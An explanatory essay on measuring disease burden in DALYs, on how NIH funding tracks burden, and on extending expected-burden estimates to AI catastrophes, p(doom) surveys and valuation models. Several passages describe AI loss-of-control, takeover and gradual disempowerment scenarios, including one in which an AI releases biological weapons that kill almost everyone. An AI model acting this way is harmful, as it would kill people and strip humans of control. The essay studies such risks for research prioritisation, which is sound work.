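# Measuring the expected burden of catastrophic risks when setting research priorities

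## How disease burden is measured and used to set research priorities

The burden of disease is the amount of healthy life that a population loses to illness, injury and early death. Epidemiologists estimate it for each cause in each past year, and research funders look at the estimates when they decide which diseases deserve more money. Some researchers want to add future catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics and disasters caused by artificial intelligence, by multiplying the probability of each event by the losses it would cause.

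### Deaths and ill health in one unit

The standard unit is the disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost, whether to early death or to ill health, and a cause's total is a simple sum:

DALYs = YLLs + YLDs

Years of life lost (YLLs) measure the burden from deaths. They are the number of deaths at each age multiplied by the number of years that people of that age could still have expected to live, summed over all ages. For example, using round numbers, if a disease kills 100 people aged 30 with 60 years left to live and 400 people aged 70 with 20 years left, the deaths at 30 account for 100 × 60 = 6,000 YLLs and the deaths at 70 account for 400 × 20 = 8,000. The total is 14,000 YLLs, and more than two fifths of it comes from the one fifth of deaths that occurred at age 30.

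Years lived with disability (YLDs) measure the burden on people living with an illness. To calculate them, researchers multiply the number of people with a condition by its disability weight, which ranges from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. If the same disease leaves 10,000 people ill throughout the year and its weight is 0.2, it causes 10,000 × 0.2 = 2,000 YLDs. Adding the years of life lost brings its burden for the year to 16,000 DALYs.

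Most worldwide figures come from the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington coordinates. Its researchers use one standard for everybody to estimate how much longer a person who died could have expected to live. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025) explains that they derive this standard life expectancy from the lowest death rate in any country at each age. A death at 30 therefore counts as the same number of lost years in Chad as in Japan. The standard is well above what most people can expect. Worldwide life expectancy at birth was 73.3 years in 2023, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026).

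The collaborators estimate 60.0 million deaths and 1.81 billion years of life lost (YLLs) in 2023, or about 30 YLLs per death. The average is higher for causes that kill younger people, at about 39 for lower respiratory infections and 49 for HIV/AIDS. Ranking causes by YLLs can therefore produce quite a different order from ranking them by deaths.

Two details of the GBD method matter for catastrophes. First, GBD combines disability weights by multiplication when a person has several conditions at once, so nobody can lose more than one year of health per year of life. A person with two conditions weighted 0.2 and 0.3 loses 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.44 of a year, not 0.5. Second, GBD counts YLDs in the years when people are ill but counts all YLLs in the year of death, without discounting later years. Someone who dies at 30 in 2023 adds all 60 lost years to the 2023 total. A disaster that killed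 a large part of the population would therefore add its whole loss to a single year's total.

### The 2023 figures

The latest GBD round covers the years up to 2023 and appeared in October 2025. The GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators (2025), in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, give these worldwide totals, with 95% uncertainty intervals:

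| Cause, 2023 | DALYs (millions) | Interval (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 2,800 | 2,570–3,080 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 193 | 176–209 |
| Stroke | 157 | 141–172 |
| Diabetes | 90.2 | 75.2–107 |

Early death accounts for roughly two thirds of the 2.80 billion DALYs, and ill health accounts for the rest. Heart disease, stroke and diabetes are the three largest non-communicable causes, but not the three largest causes overall. Lower respiratory infections caused 98.4 million YLLs, enough to rank above diabetes even without counting their YLDs, and neonatal disorders accounted for more YLLs than any other cause in 2023.

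No newer GBD round has replaced these figures. The World Health Organization (WHO) has its own series, the Global Health Estimates, but the new edition released on 2 October 2026 also stops at 2023 (WHO, 2026). The two series agree closely on total deaths. WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* reports 61 million deaths in 2023.

A cause's rank depends partly on how broadly its category is defined. GBD sorts causes into four levels, with cardiovascular disease at the second, stroke at the third, and ischaemic stroke at the fourth. Commonly quoted rankings generally use the third level. Splitting stroke into its types would move each type down the list, while merging it with heart disease would create a category with a far larger burden than any other.

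GBD also publishes a ranking of risk factors, such as smoking and air pollution, which is easily confused with its ranking of diseases. High systolic blood pressure accounts for 8.4% of all DALYs, or about 235 million, which is more than heart disease. But most of those DALYs come from heart disease and stroke caused by high blood pressure, so adding the risk factor to a list of diseases would count the same lost years twice. Anyone adding a new hazard to the list has to check that its deaths are not already counted under another cause.

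### Research spending against burden

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, is the best-studied example of a funder that uses burden. In the 1990s members of Congress complained that its spending on particular diseases did not match the harm those diseases did. Congress asked the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, to look into the complaint, and in 1998 the institute recommended that NIH give burden more consideration. Burden is now one of the factors NIH considers, as *Assessment of Prevention Research Measuring Leading Risk Factors and Causes of Mortality* notes. NIH has no formula for converting DALYs into funding, so researchers have had to infer from its budgets how much weight it gives burden.

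Gross, Anderson and Powe set the pattern in 1999 with a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They took 29 conditions and compared NIH's spending on each in 1996 with several measures of how much harm it did in the United States. The number of people with a disease bore no relation to its funding, and neither did the number of new cases. Deaths and YLLs bore a weak one. DALYs did best, and they explained 39% of the variance in funding. (At 100%, knowing a disease's DALYs would be enough to predict its budget exactly. At 0%, it would be no help at all.)

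A decade later, Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011) repeated the exercise in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, using 2006 budgets, 2004 burden and a matching set of 29 conditions. The share of variation in funding explained by burden had fallen to 33%. A condition with twice the DALYs of another received on average 37% more money, but some conditions were far from this trend. NIH spent $2.9 billion on AIDS, which accounted for 583,000 DALYs in North America, and $67 million on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which accounted for 1.6 million. That is nearly $5,000 per DALY for the first and about $41 for the second. Depression had the largest shortfall, receiving $719 million less than its burden predicted. Adding the income of disease charities to the model raised the explained share to 41%, which is consistent with organised advocacy influencing funding but does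 not prove it.

Gillum and colleagues also tested whether NIH might have been setting its budgets according to worldwide disease burden, or according to burden projected for 2015 and 2030. Neither fitted the budgets any better.

Later work suggests that funding follows past budgets more closely than disease burden. Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, covered 46 diseases and found that DALYs in 2019 explained 29% of the variance in 2019 funding, while funding in 2008 explained 88%. Once the model included 2008 funding, burden added nothing statistically significant. Growth in a disease's burden over the eleven years was barely correlated with growth in its funding (0.08). The big exception to the persistence of past budgets was Alzheimer's disease and other dementias, for which spending rose from $530 million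 to $2.4 billion after adjustment for inflation, even though their share of US DALYs stayed at 1.8%.

Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations*, found the weakest relation. Between 1994 and 2019, DALYs explained 5% to 23% of the variation in NIH spending when they excluded HIV/AIDS, and almost none when they included it. Their figures are not directly comparable with those of the earlier studies, which took logarithms of both quantities and so reduced the influence of extreme values. Carter and Gevorkian used plain percentage shares, so one disease with a huge budget and a small burden can outweigh the other 26 in the result. Taken together, the studies suggest that burden has some relation to NIH spending, that it probably explains less than about a third of the variation, and that the relation has not strengthened since Congress asked for it to.

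A mismatch between funding and burden is a failure only if money ought to follow burden, and there is a serious argument that it should not. A funder cannot tell from the size of a disease's burden how much of it research would remove. Suppose one disease causes 100 million DALYs a year and another $1 billion of research would cut that by 0.1%, while a second disease causes 5 million and the same money would cut that by 10%. The first grant would avert 100,000 DALYs a year and the second 500,000, even though the second disease has one-twentieth of the burden. The Institute of Medicine's 1998 report allowed for this by listing the quality of the research, scientific opportunity, a diversified portfolio and adequate infrastructure as criteria alongside public health needs. Gillum and colleagues accept that for this reason nobody should expect funding to match burden perfectly. They add that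 basic science took about 55% of NIH's spending, and that much of this work is not specific to any disease.

Ballreich and colleagues doubt that scientific opportunity explains the pattern they found. If it did, the diseases most promising for research in 2019 would have to be almost exactly the same as in 2008, and research prospects usually change more than that. This is a good argument for reform at NIH, but it doesn't justify allocating funds strictly by DALYs, which would also ignore scientific opportunity.

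There is little evidence on what research spending achieves. In *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding*, Nimgaonkar, Mughal and colleagues (2022) compared total NIH funding for 38 disease categories from 2006 to 2017 with the change in each category's DALYs over the same period. They found no significant relation. HIV/AIDS did far better than its funding would predict, and drug abuse did far worse. They acknowledge that eleven years may be too short for laboratory work to reach patients. Overdose deaths also depend on much more than research. They also found that diseases with more funding in 2007 had more DALYs in 2017, and took this to imply that the research did some good. That inference seems backwards. If diseases with a large burden attract more funding and their burden stays large, the same correlation would appear even if the research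 achieved nothing.

*Estimating the NIH Efficient Frontier* judges spending by how much it reduces disease burden, regardless of how large the burden was initially. Cost-effectiveness analysis does the same, ranking projects by health gained per dollar. Under either approach, burden has a more limited use as an upper limit on benefit, because no research programme can avert more DALYs than its disease would otherwise cause. A funder can use it to decide which problems to examine more closely, and then estimate what the money would achieve.

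### Hazards that have not struck

A ceiling is useful only if it is roughly right, and for rare events last year's burden can be far off. COVID-19 did not appear in any ranking for 2018 because the disease did not yet exist. By 2021 it was the leading cause of death in the world, and by 2023 it was twentieth, according to the Causes of Death Collaborators. Those ranks use age-standardised rates, which are the death rates countries would have if they all had the same mix of ages. COVID-19 was also the leading cause of YLLs in 2021, the only year since 1990 in which neonatal disorders were not. *COVID-19 Drops Out Of World's Top 10 Causes Of Death* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in WHO's series, which ranks causes by number of deaths, COVID-19 topped the list in 2021 and fell out of the top ten in 2023.

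A funder that reset its budget every year to match the latest ranking of disease burden would have spent nothing on COVID-19 before the pandemic, when work on coronavirus vaccines and surveillance could have done the most good. It would have made the disease its first priority once millions of people had died, then cut the funding within a couple of years. Publication delays make this worse. The figures for 2023, for example, came out in late 2025.

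Funders do not set budgets by measured disease burden alone. After the anthrax letters of 2001 and the SARS outbreak that began in 2002, the NIH institute for infectious diseases mounted what Gillum and colleagues describe as a concerted response to bioterrorism, which they suspect raised the budget for pneumonia research. They also mention the danger of further spread as one possible justification for the large sums that went to AIDS. In such cases, officials were paying for protection against something that might happen, but they had no figure for that risk to compare with the DALYs of heart disease.

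One way to get such a figure is to average over a longer period. A century of influenza records smooths the pandemics into an annual rate, and this is reasonable for hazards that recur. It doesn't work for hazards that have never occurred, because their average is zero over any past period, however dangerous they are. Projections like the ones Gillum and colleagues tried don't help either, because they extend the trends of existing diseases.

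The proposed repair is to replace the observed burden with an expected one. Observed burden is the number of deaths or DALYs that a cause is estimated to have produced in a past year. Expected burden is the number that a possible event would produce, multiplied by the probability that it happens in a stated period. Per year, and counting deaths only:

Expected DALYs per year = annual hazard × conditional death toll × years of life lost per death

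The annual hazard is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The conditional death toll is the number of deaths to expect if it does. For an event with a 1% annual hazard that would kill 10 million people, at GBD's average of 30 years per death, the expected burden is 0.01 × 10 million × 30 = 3 million DALYs a year, or one thirtieth of diabetes. For an event with an annual hazard of 0.3% that would kill a billion people, it is 90 million, level with diabetes. (Thirty years is probably too low for a disaster that strikes all ages alike, since most people who die in an ordinary year are old.)

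Diabetes causes about 90 million DALYs every year, and GBD's estimate ranges from 75 to 107 million. The billion-death event's 90 million is an expected annual burden that nobody will ever observe, because the event causes no DALYs in almost every year and 30 billion in the year it occurs, more than ten times the world's entire burden for 2023. GBD bases its estimates for diseases and injuries on more than 120,000 data sources, but there is no count of past billion-death events from which to estimate the hazard. If the true hazard is ten times lower than 0.3%, the expected burden falls to 9 million DALYs a year, a tenth of that from diabetes. If it is ten times higher, the expected burden rises to 900 million, more than that of heart disease, stroke and diabetes combined.

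## Deciding which AI outcomes to count

Researchers can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe, or the loss from it, until they define the event. "AI catastrophe" could mean a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, or a peaceful and prosperous world in which people no longer decide anything important. The second outcome might involve no extra deaths, so a ranking by DALYs would put it at the bottom.

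### Four outcomes and their scores

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three permanent outcomes from disasters that people can recover from. Extinction means every human has died. After an irreversible collapse, some people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to build a viable civilisation. Under permanent disempowerment, people may live comfortably, but they have lost any meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it.

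The table below scores each outcome for a world of 8 billion people with an average of 50 years left to live. The death tolls are illustrative.

| Outcome | Assumption | DALYs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable disaster | 10% of people die and society rebuilds | 40 billion |
| Irreversible collapse | 50% die and the survivors never rebuild | 200 billion, plus early deaths in later years |
| Permanent disempowerment | Nobody dies or falls ill | 0 |
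| Extinction | Everyone dies | 400 billion |

Extinction would count as about 140 times the world's entire disease burden for 2023. This figure includes the remaining years of people alive at the time but excludes future generations. The disease burden would be zero from the following year onwards, because nobody would be left to lose healthy years.

If a disaster killed half of humanity, those deaths would account for 200 billion DALYs whether the survivors rebuilt within a century or never did. The difference would appear only if the analyst also counted losses in later years. If 2% of the 4 billion survivors died each year, with an average of 45 years left by GBD's standard, they would lose 3.6 billion YLLs a year, twice the 2023 total in a population half the size.

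Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish extinction from a loss of the ability to reproduce. An event that made everyone infertile and did no other harm would end humanity within about a century without causing any early deaths. Its DALYs would come only from the disability weight for infertility, which is small.

Because disempowerment counts as zero DALYs, a borrowed forecast that includes it can overstate the expected burden. People who work on AI often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability they put on an AI catastrophe, but they do not all mean the same thing by doom. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) defines it as human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Suppose a forecaster puts 10% on doom in that sense, made up of 4% for extinction and 6% for a healthy population without power. Multiplying the full 10% by the 400 billion DALYs for extinction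 gives 40 billion expected DALYs, but the answer should be 16 billion, because only the 4% counts.

Published scenarios often don't clearly separate extinction from disempowerment. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. The report excluded disempowerment as too uncertain, yet one of its four extinction scenarios comes from Dung's argument about permanent disempowerment. Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment.

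### Losses without deaths

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing it. They think economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because none of these could run without people. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so firms have to produce what ordinary people want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even a destructive ideology needs living followers, which limits the harm it can do to them.

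If AI systems can do the work, police the streets and spread the ideas more cheaply than people can, all of these limits weaken. Nobody has to plan the change, because firms and states that keep people in charge will lose out to rivals that don't. Fixing one part of the problem can make another part worse. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then rely on the state for income, while the state would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which have less need to answer to their citizens.

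Disempowerment by AI could take a milder or a more severe form, and only the severe form would raise the burden of disease. In the milder form, called relative disempowerment, people stay well off while their share of influence shrinks towards zero. Medicine would probably improve, so DALYs could fall. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar pathway, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford to survive. GBD would count those deaths under malnutrition, infections and other familiar causes, so its cause-of-death figures would not show AI's role.

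*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts like the gradual scenario for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption. This is a reason to give the scenario a lower probability, but it doesn't show that nothing would be lost if the scenario happened.

Lasting authoritarian rule has the same problem. GBD would count the people a regime killed or injured but not the freedom everyone else lost. If a permanent dictatorship over a billion people executed 10,000 of them a year, each with 40 years left to live, the burden would be 400,000 DALYs a year, or less than half a percent of the burden of diabetes. More complete control could even lower the figure. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it started. It would then have fewer protests to put down by force. They also point out that past regimes depended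 on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. A regime that ran on AI might survive such a failure.

Even extreme suffering adds at most one DALY per person per year. A billion people who spent 50 years in constant agony would therefore add at most 50 billion DALYs, the same total as if they had been killed painlessly at the start. Some people would regard the agony as far worse, but disability weights between 0 and 1 cannot reflect that.

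GBD also covers only humans, so harm to animals or digital minds (AI systems or simulated beings that might be conscious) adds nothing to the total. Even an analyst who decided that digital minds matter would need a standard life expectancy to calculate their YLLs, and it is hard to say what that would be for a program that someone can pause, copy and restart.

### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to give disempowerment a disability weight. If 8 billion people lived their remaining 50 years with a weight of w, they would lose w × 400 billion DALYs, so choosing w means deciding how bad disempowerment is as a fraction of extinction. With a weight of 0.01, the loss is 80 million DALYs a year, slightly less than the loss from diabetes. With a weight of 0.1, it is 800 million a year, more than the loss from heart disease, stroke and diabetes combined.

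GBD cannot supply the right number for a loss of political influence, because a person can have no political influence and still be healthy. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* measures health loss, and its weights come largely from surveys that ask people which of two imaginary individuals is healthier.

The weight is also hard to apply consistently. At 0.1, every billion people living under a dictatorship today would add 100 million DALYs a year to the current list, again more than diabetes. A funder who finds that absurd needs a reason to apply the weight only to AI. A DALY is one lost year whether or not the loss ever ends, so it isn't enough to give the obvious reason, that the AI outcome would be permanent while people can hope to outlast a dictator.

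Stix and colleagues suggest that future researchers could measure wellbeing instead. The usual unit, the WELLBY, is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a 0-to-10 scale, for one year. If disempowerment lowered everyone's satisfaction by one point for 50 years, the loss would be 400 billion WELLBYs. To compare that with extinction, researchers must also judge the score at which a life is no better than death. Suppose people now average 5. If the threshold is 0, the loss from extinction over the same 50 years is 2,000 billion WELLBYs, five times the loss from disempowerment. If the threshold is 2, the loss is 1,200 billion, three times as much. With a threshold above 0, WELLBYs can also count some lives as worse than death, which DALYs cannot.

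People without power might still be perfectly content. Kulveit and colleagues think that entertainment and mood-lifting drugs could become abundant even as necessities grow expensive. They also expect AI to shape the culture from which people learn what to want. Surveys might then show higher life satisfaction despite the loss of power.

An analyst can instead leave these losses out of the DALY total and report them in a separate column. An entry for disempowerment might list 8 billion people permanently affected, a 2% probability this century, and a DALY score of zero. Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that could support such a column, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of money AI systems spend unsupervised. The risks would no longer have a single ranking, but this seems acceptable because any such ranking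 would depend almost entirely on a made-up weight.

### What a price on extinction rests on

Deaths, illness and lost output can all be priced in money, which might avoid the difficulty. Stix and colleagues price human extinction at $543.5 trillion, the average of two estimates. The higher, $600 trillion, comes from Richard Posner's 2004 book *Catastrophe*, in which he values each life at $50,000. The lower, $487 trillion, is the total wealth of the world, on the reasoning that extinction would mean losing all of it.

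Neither estimate is reliable. At $50,000 per life, $600 trillion corresponds to 12 billion lives, but the 8 billion people alive today would come to only $400 trillion. Stix and colleagues use 8 billion when they estimate the cost of a pandemic that kills 25% to 35% of humanity at $100 trillion to $140 trillion. World wealth does not measure what lives are worth, since by that method extinction would become twice as bad if share and house prices doubled. The two estimates seem to support each other only because wealth per person, at about $61,000, happens to be close to Posner's $50,000.

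Economists usually value lives with the value of a statistical life (VSL), the money people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, expressed per death prevented. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses a US figure of about $10 million for a 40-year-old, or $250,000 for each remaining year. At $10 million each, 8 billion lives would be valued at $80,000 trillion, almost 150 times the *Playbook* figure of $543.5 trillion. The $80,000 trillion estimate is too high for the whole world, because people with lower incomes cannot pay as much for safety. But the *Playbook* figure is only about $1,360 per DALY, which is very low.

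The *Playbook* prices are also hard to compare with one another. In one of its milder scenarios, an AI email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful. Stix and colleagues assume that 2.74 million more American adults develop an anxiety disorder, and they put the medical bills at $6.32 billion a year. With an illustrative disability weight of 0.1, those people would lose 274,000 DALYs a year, at about $23,000 per DALY. A healthy year lost to anxiety in the United States would then cost 17 times as much as a healthy year lost to extinction.

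Stix and colleagues want their scale to reflect persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm, as well as severity. But they use the same dollar figure for both, so persistence gets no separate weight. They acknowledge that economic impact may not be the perfect proxy. For relative disempowerment, it could be worse than no measure, because GDP would be growing quickly and the loss would look like a gain.

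### Cause of death or risk factor

Even when people die, the deaths may not belong in a row labelled "AI". *Global burden of 369 diseases and injuries in 204 countries and territories* describes GBD's list of causes as "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive", so each death goes under exactly one cause. A death from a virus that a terrorist designed with AI would count as an infectious disease or an attack, and a death in a nuclear war that an AI system set off would count as a war death.

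Researchers who study catastrophes do not sort deaths into strictly separate categories. One scenario in the *Playbook*, taken from the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, ends with an AI releasing a dozen biological weapons that kill almost everyone. Stix and colleagues classify it as human extinction. A pandemic researcher could reasonably classify it as an engineered pandemic, and an AI researcher as an AI takeover. If a funder adds up estimates from all three fields, it counts the same deaths three times.

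Suppose one team estimates the expected burden of pandemics at 10 million DALYs a year, and another estimates the same for wars. A third team estimates 8 million for AI disasters, made up of 3 million from AI-assisted pandemics, 2 million from AI-triggered wars and 3 million from other AI disasters.

| | Teams' estimates (million DALYs a year) | Each death counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | 10 | 10 |
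| Wars | 10 | 10 |
| AI disasters | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 28 | 23 |

Adding the teams' estimates overstates the total by 5 million DALYs. Counting each death once corrects this but reduces the figure in the AI row to 3 million, which understates the harm AI could be involved in.

GBD handles this kind of involvement with a separate list of risk factors. For each one, researchers estimate how much of the burden would disappear if people's exposure to it changed. These shares can overlap. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* gives the example of oesophageal cancer, for which GBD attributed 39.1% of deaths to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit, 18.6% to high body mass index and 7.3% to chewing tobacco. These five shares alone add up to 115.8%.

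The individual figures are sound. *The contribution of major depression to the global burden of ischemic heart disease* explains that most diseases have several causes and that some risk factors act through others. If a heavy drinker who also smoked dies of cancer, avoiding either alcohol or cigarettes might have prevented the death, so it counts towards both.

Adding the shares of cases attributed to different exposures can overstate their combined share, even when nobody has more than one exposure. In a worked example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, two exposures separately account for about 17% and 38% of cases. Adding them gives about 54%, but the correct combined share is about 44%. Each separate share is too large because its calculation leaves the other exposure's extra cases out of the total.

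In most scenarios, AI fits the risk-factor list better than the cause list. In the example above, its attributable burden would be the full 8 million DALYs. Suppose every AI-assisted pandemic also required a company that sold dangerous DNA without checking the buyer. Either removing the AI or checking the buyers would then prevent the 3 million DALYs from these pandemics. Those 3 million would count towards the attributable burden of both AI and unchecked sales, so adding the two burdens would count them twice.

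An attributable burden also depends on the comparison the analyst chooses. According to *Global, regional, and national burden of oral cancer from 1990 to 2021*, GBD compares actual exposure with the level at which risk is lowest, rather than with zero exposure. For AI, the comparison might be a world without the technology or a world with AI and the best available safeguards. If those safeguards would cut the 8 million DALYs to 2 million, the burden attributable to poor safety is 6 million.

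The attributable burden is the more useful figure for a funder of AI safety research, because the research might prevent AI-assisted pandemics as well as AI takeovers. AI should then be listed with high blood pressure and other risk factors rather than with diseases.

### Subtracting the lives that AI saves

The burden so far is gross, meaning it counts the harm from AI but not the benefit. AI might also help cure diseases, which could avert many DALYs. Suppose AI brings a 0.1% annual hazard of extinction, which gives an expected burden of 0.001 × 400 billion = 400 million DALYs a year. If AI also cuts the world's 2.8 billion annual DALYs by 10%, it averts 280 million, leaving a net burden of 120 million. If the cut is 20%, it averts 560 million, which is more than the expected burden, so AI no longer counts as a problem on this measure.

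Jones works through a trade of this kind. The working paper, later published as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, asks how large a one-off chance of extinction society should accept for an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. Much depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called risk aversion. When it equals 2, a year of life in Jones's model is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to its level today. A year is worth 6 now, a figure based on the US value of a statistical life, and it can never be worth more than 7 however rich people become. Adding up all future years gives

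Welfare = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

where g is the growth rate of consumption and r is the death rate plus one percentage point for discounting, after allowing for births. Without AI, the death rate is 1% and growth is 2%, so welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. Growth of 10% raises it to 341.7. Society should therefore accept a risk of up to 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

If AI also halves the death rate, welfare rises to 458 and the acceptable risk to 29%. Greater wealth can raise the value of a year only from 6 to 7, but halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units". Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 1.9% to 26.5% when risk aversion is 3, and from 35% to 57% when it is close to 1, where consumption can go on adding value almost without limit. Giving more weight to the future can push the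 acceptable risk above 90%, because later generations would live longer too.

These very large risks depend on an assumption that Jones points out. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. The same is true of expected DALYs, where a 10% chance of extinction and the recoverable disaster in the first table both come to 40 billion. Many people think extinction is worse than this equivalence implies, and for them the acceptable risk would be lower.

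Growiec and Prettner find a far stricter limit. Society should accept an immediate risk of doom only if it is below about one in 100,000, assuming risk aversion of 2, a 3% discount rate and growth of 30% a year after AI takes over. If only risk aversion changes, to 1, their limit is 45%.

The strict limit depends heavily on the starting level of consumption. Both results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, at which the model sets the value of life to zero. With risk aversion of 2, people are then so close to the maximum possible wellbeing that growth can add almost nothing. A year of life would be worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption, compared with 6 times in Jones's model. Jones's 4.9% has a better basis because it starts from what people pay for safety.

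Growiec and Prettner also estimate that, even with risk aversion of 1, society should give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Consumption that grew by 30% a year would make up for this cut in about seven years, so the figure is less extreme than it sounds. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and a much lower figure would still support that conclusion.

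Their main results leave out any effect of AI on other causes of death. They accept that AI might reduce other extinction risks, for example by designing vaccines, but it might also increase them by designing pathogens. They see no way to tell in advance which effect would be larger.

The case for netting benefits against risks is strongest when a government is deciding whether to allow a powerful AI system at all, because both the extinction risk and the medical benefits would follow from that decision. A government that looked only at the risk could ban a system that would have saved more lives than it endangered.

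Safety research might reduce the risk of extinction without giving up any new medicines, so the medicines AI could produce are no reason for a research funder to spend less on it. Jones notes that the analysis omits safety investment, and that it may be best to delay using the AI until the risk has fallen. GBD counts road deaths in full, without subtracting the people who survive because an ambulance reached them. If AI helps to cure a disease, the DALYs for that disease will fall, so subtracting the same lives from AI's burden would count the benefit twice.

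Gross burden is therefore the better figure for a list of problems, while the benefits of AI should be counted when assessing any proposal that would delay them. Suppose a one-year pause in AI development would prevent 500 million expected DALYs but add 280 million by delaying medical advances. The pause would still be worthwhile, because it would prevent a net 220 million DALYs. Safety research that reduced the risk by the same amount without a pause would prevent the full 500 million.

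## Choosing a probability of catastrophe

After choosing an outcome, an analyst needs its probability. There is no record of AI catastrophes to count, so every published figure rests on judgement, and the figures range from less than 0.01% to 70%. Much of that spread reflects disagreement, but some arises because forecasters answer questions about different outcomes over different periods.

### Surveys of AI researchers

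The much-quoted figure of 5% comes from a survey in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), describe how they wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Each person got one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly everyone also answered a fourth question, which assumed that AI would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked how good or bad the long-run result would be. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), from the research group that ran the survey, gives the results:

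| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run result is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The first and third rows are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than the broader outcome, yet its median is twice as high. The questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

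Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked the question. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but nobody has shown that their estimate would stay near 5% if the question included such examples.

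People who fear AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about it. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, that respondents received $50, and that those who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%. Grace and colleagues report a median of 9% among those who had thought about it a lot. Selection can have a much larger effect when people choose to attend an event on the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 study, reports that a Harvard audience gave an average of 50.5% on nearly the same question before the event began.

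Bias in the other direction is also possible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Someone skilled at building AI also does not necessarily know its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety.

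The survey is now three years old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. The newest answers come from AI systems. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the first question in the table in November 2026. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk because the models learned from much of the same text, including published forecasts, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

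A more basic limitation for a burden estimate is that the survey combined extinction with disempowerment, and respondents didn't give separate probabilities for the two.

### Forecasting tournaments and panels

The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked directly about deaths. They recruited 88 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests, and 74 experts on AI and other catastrophic risks. Forecasts about 2100 cannot be scored until then, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers. This encourages careful thought, but it cannot show whether the group as a whole is right. The superforecasters earned their records mostly on geopolitical questions that were resolved much sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that their accuracy on such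 questions persists over several years.

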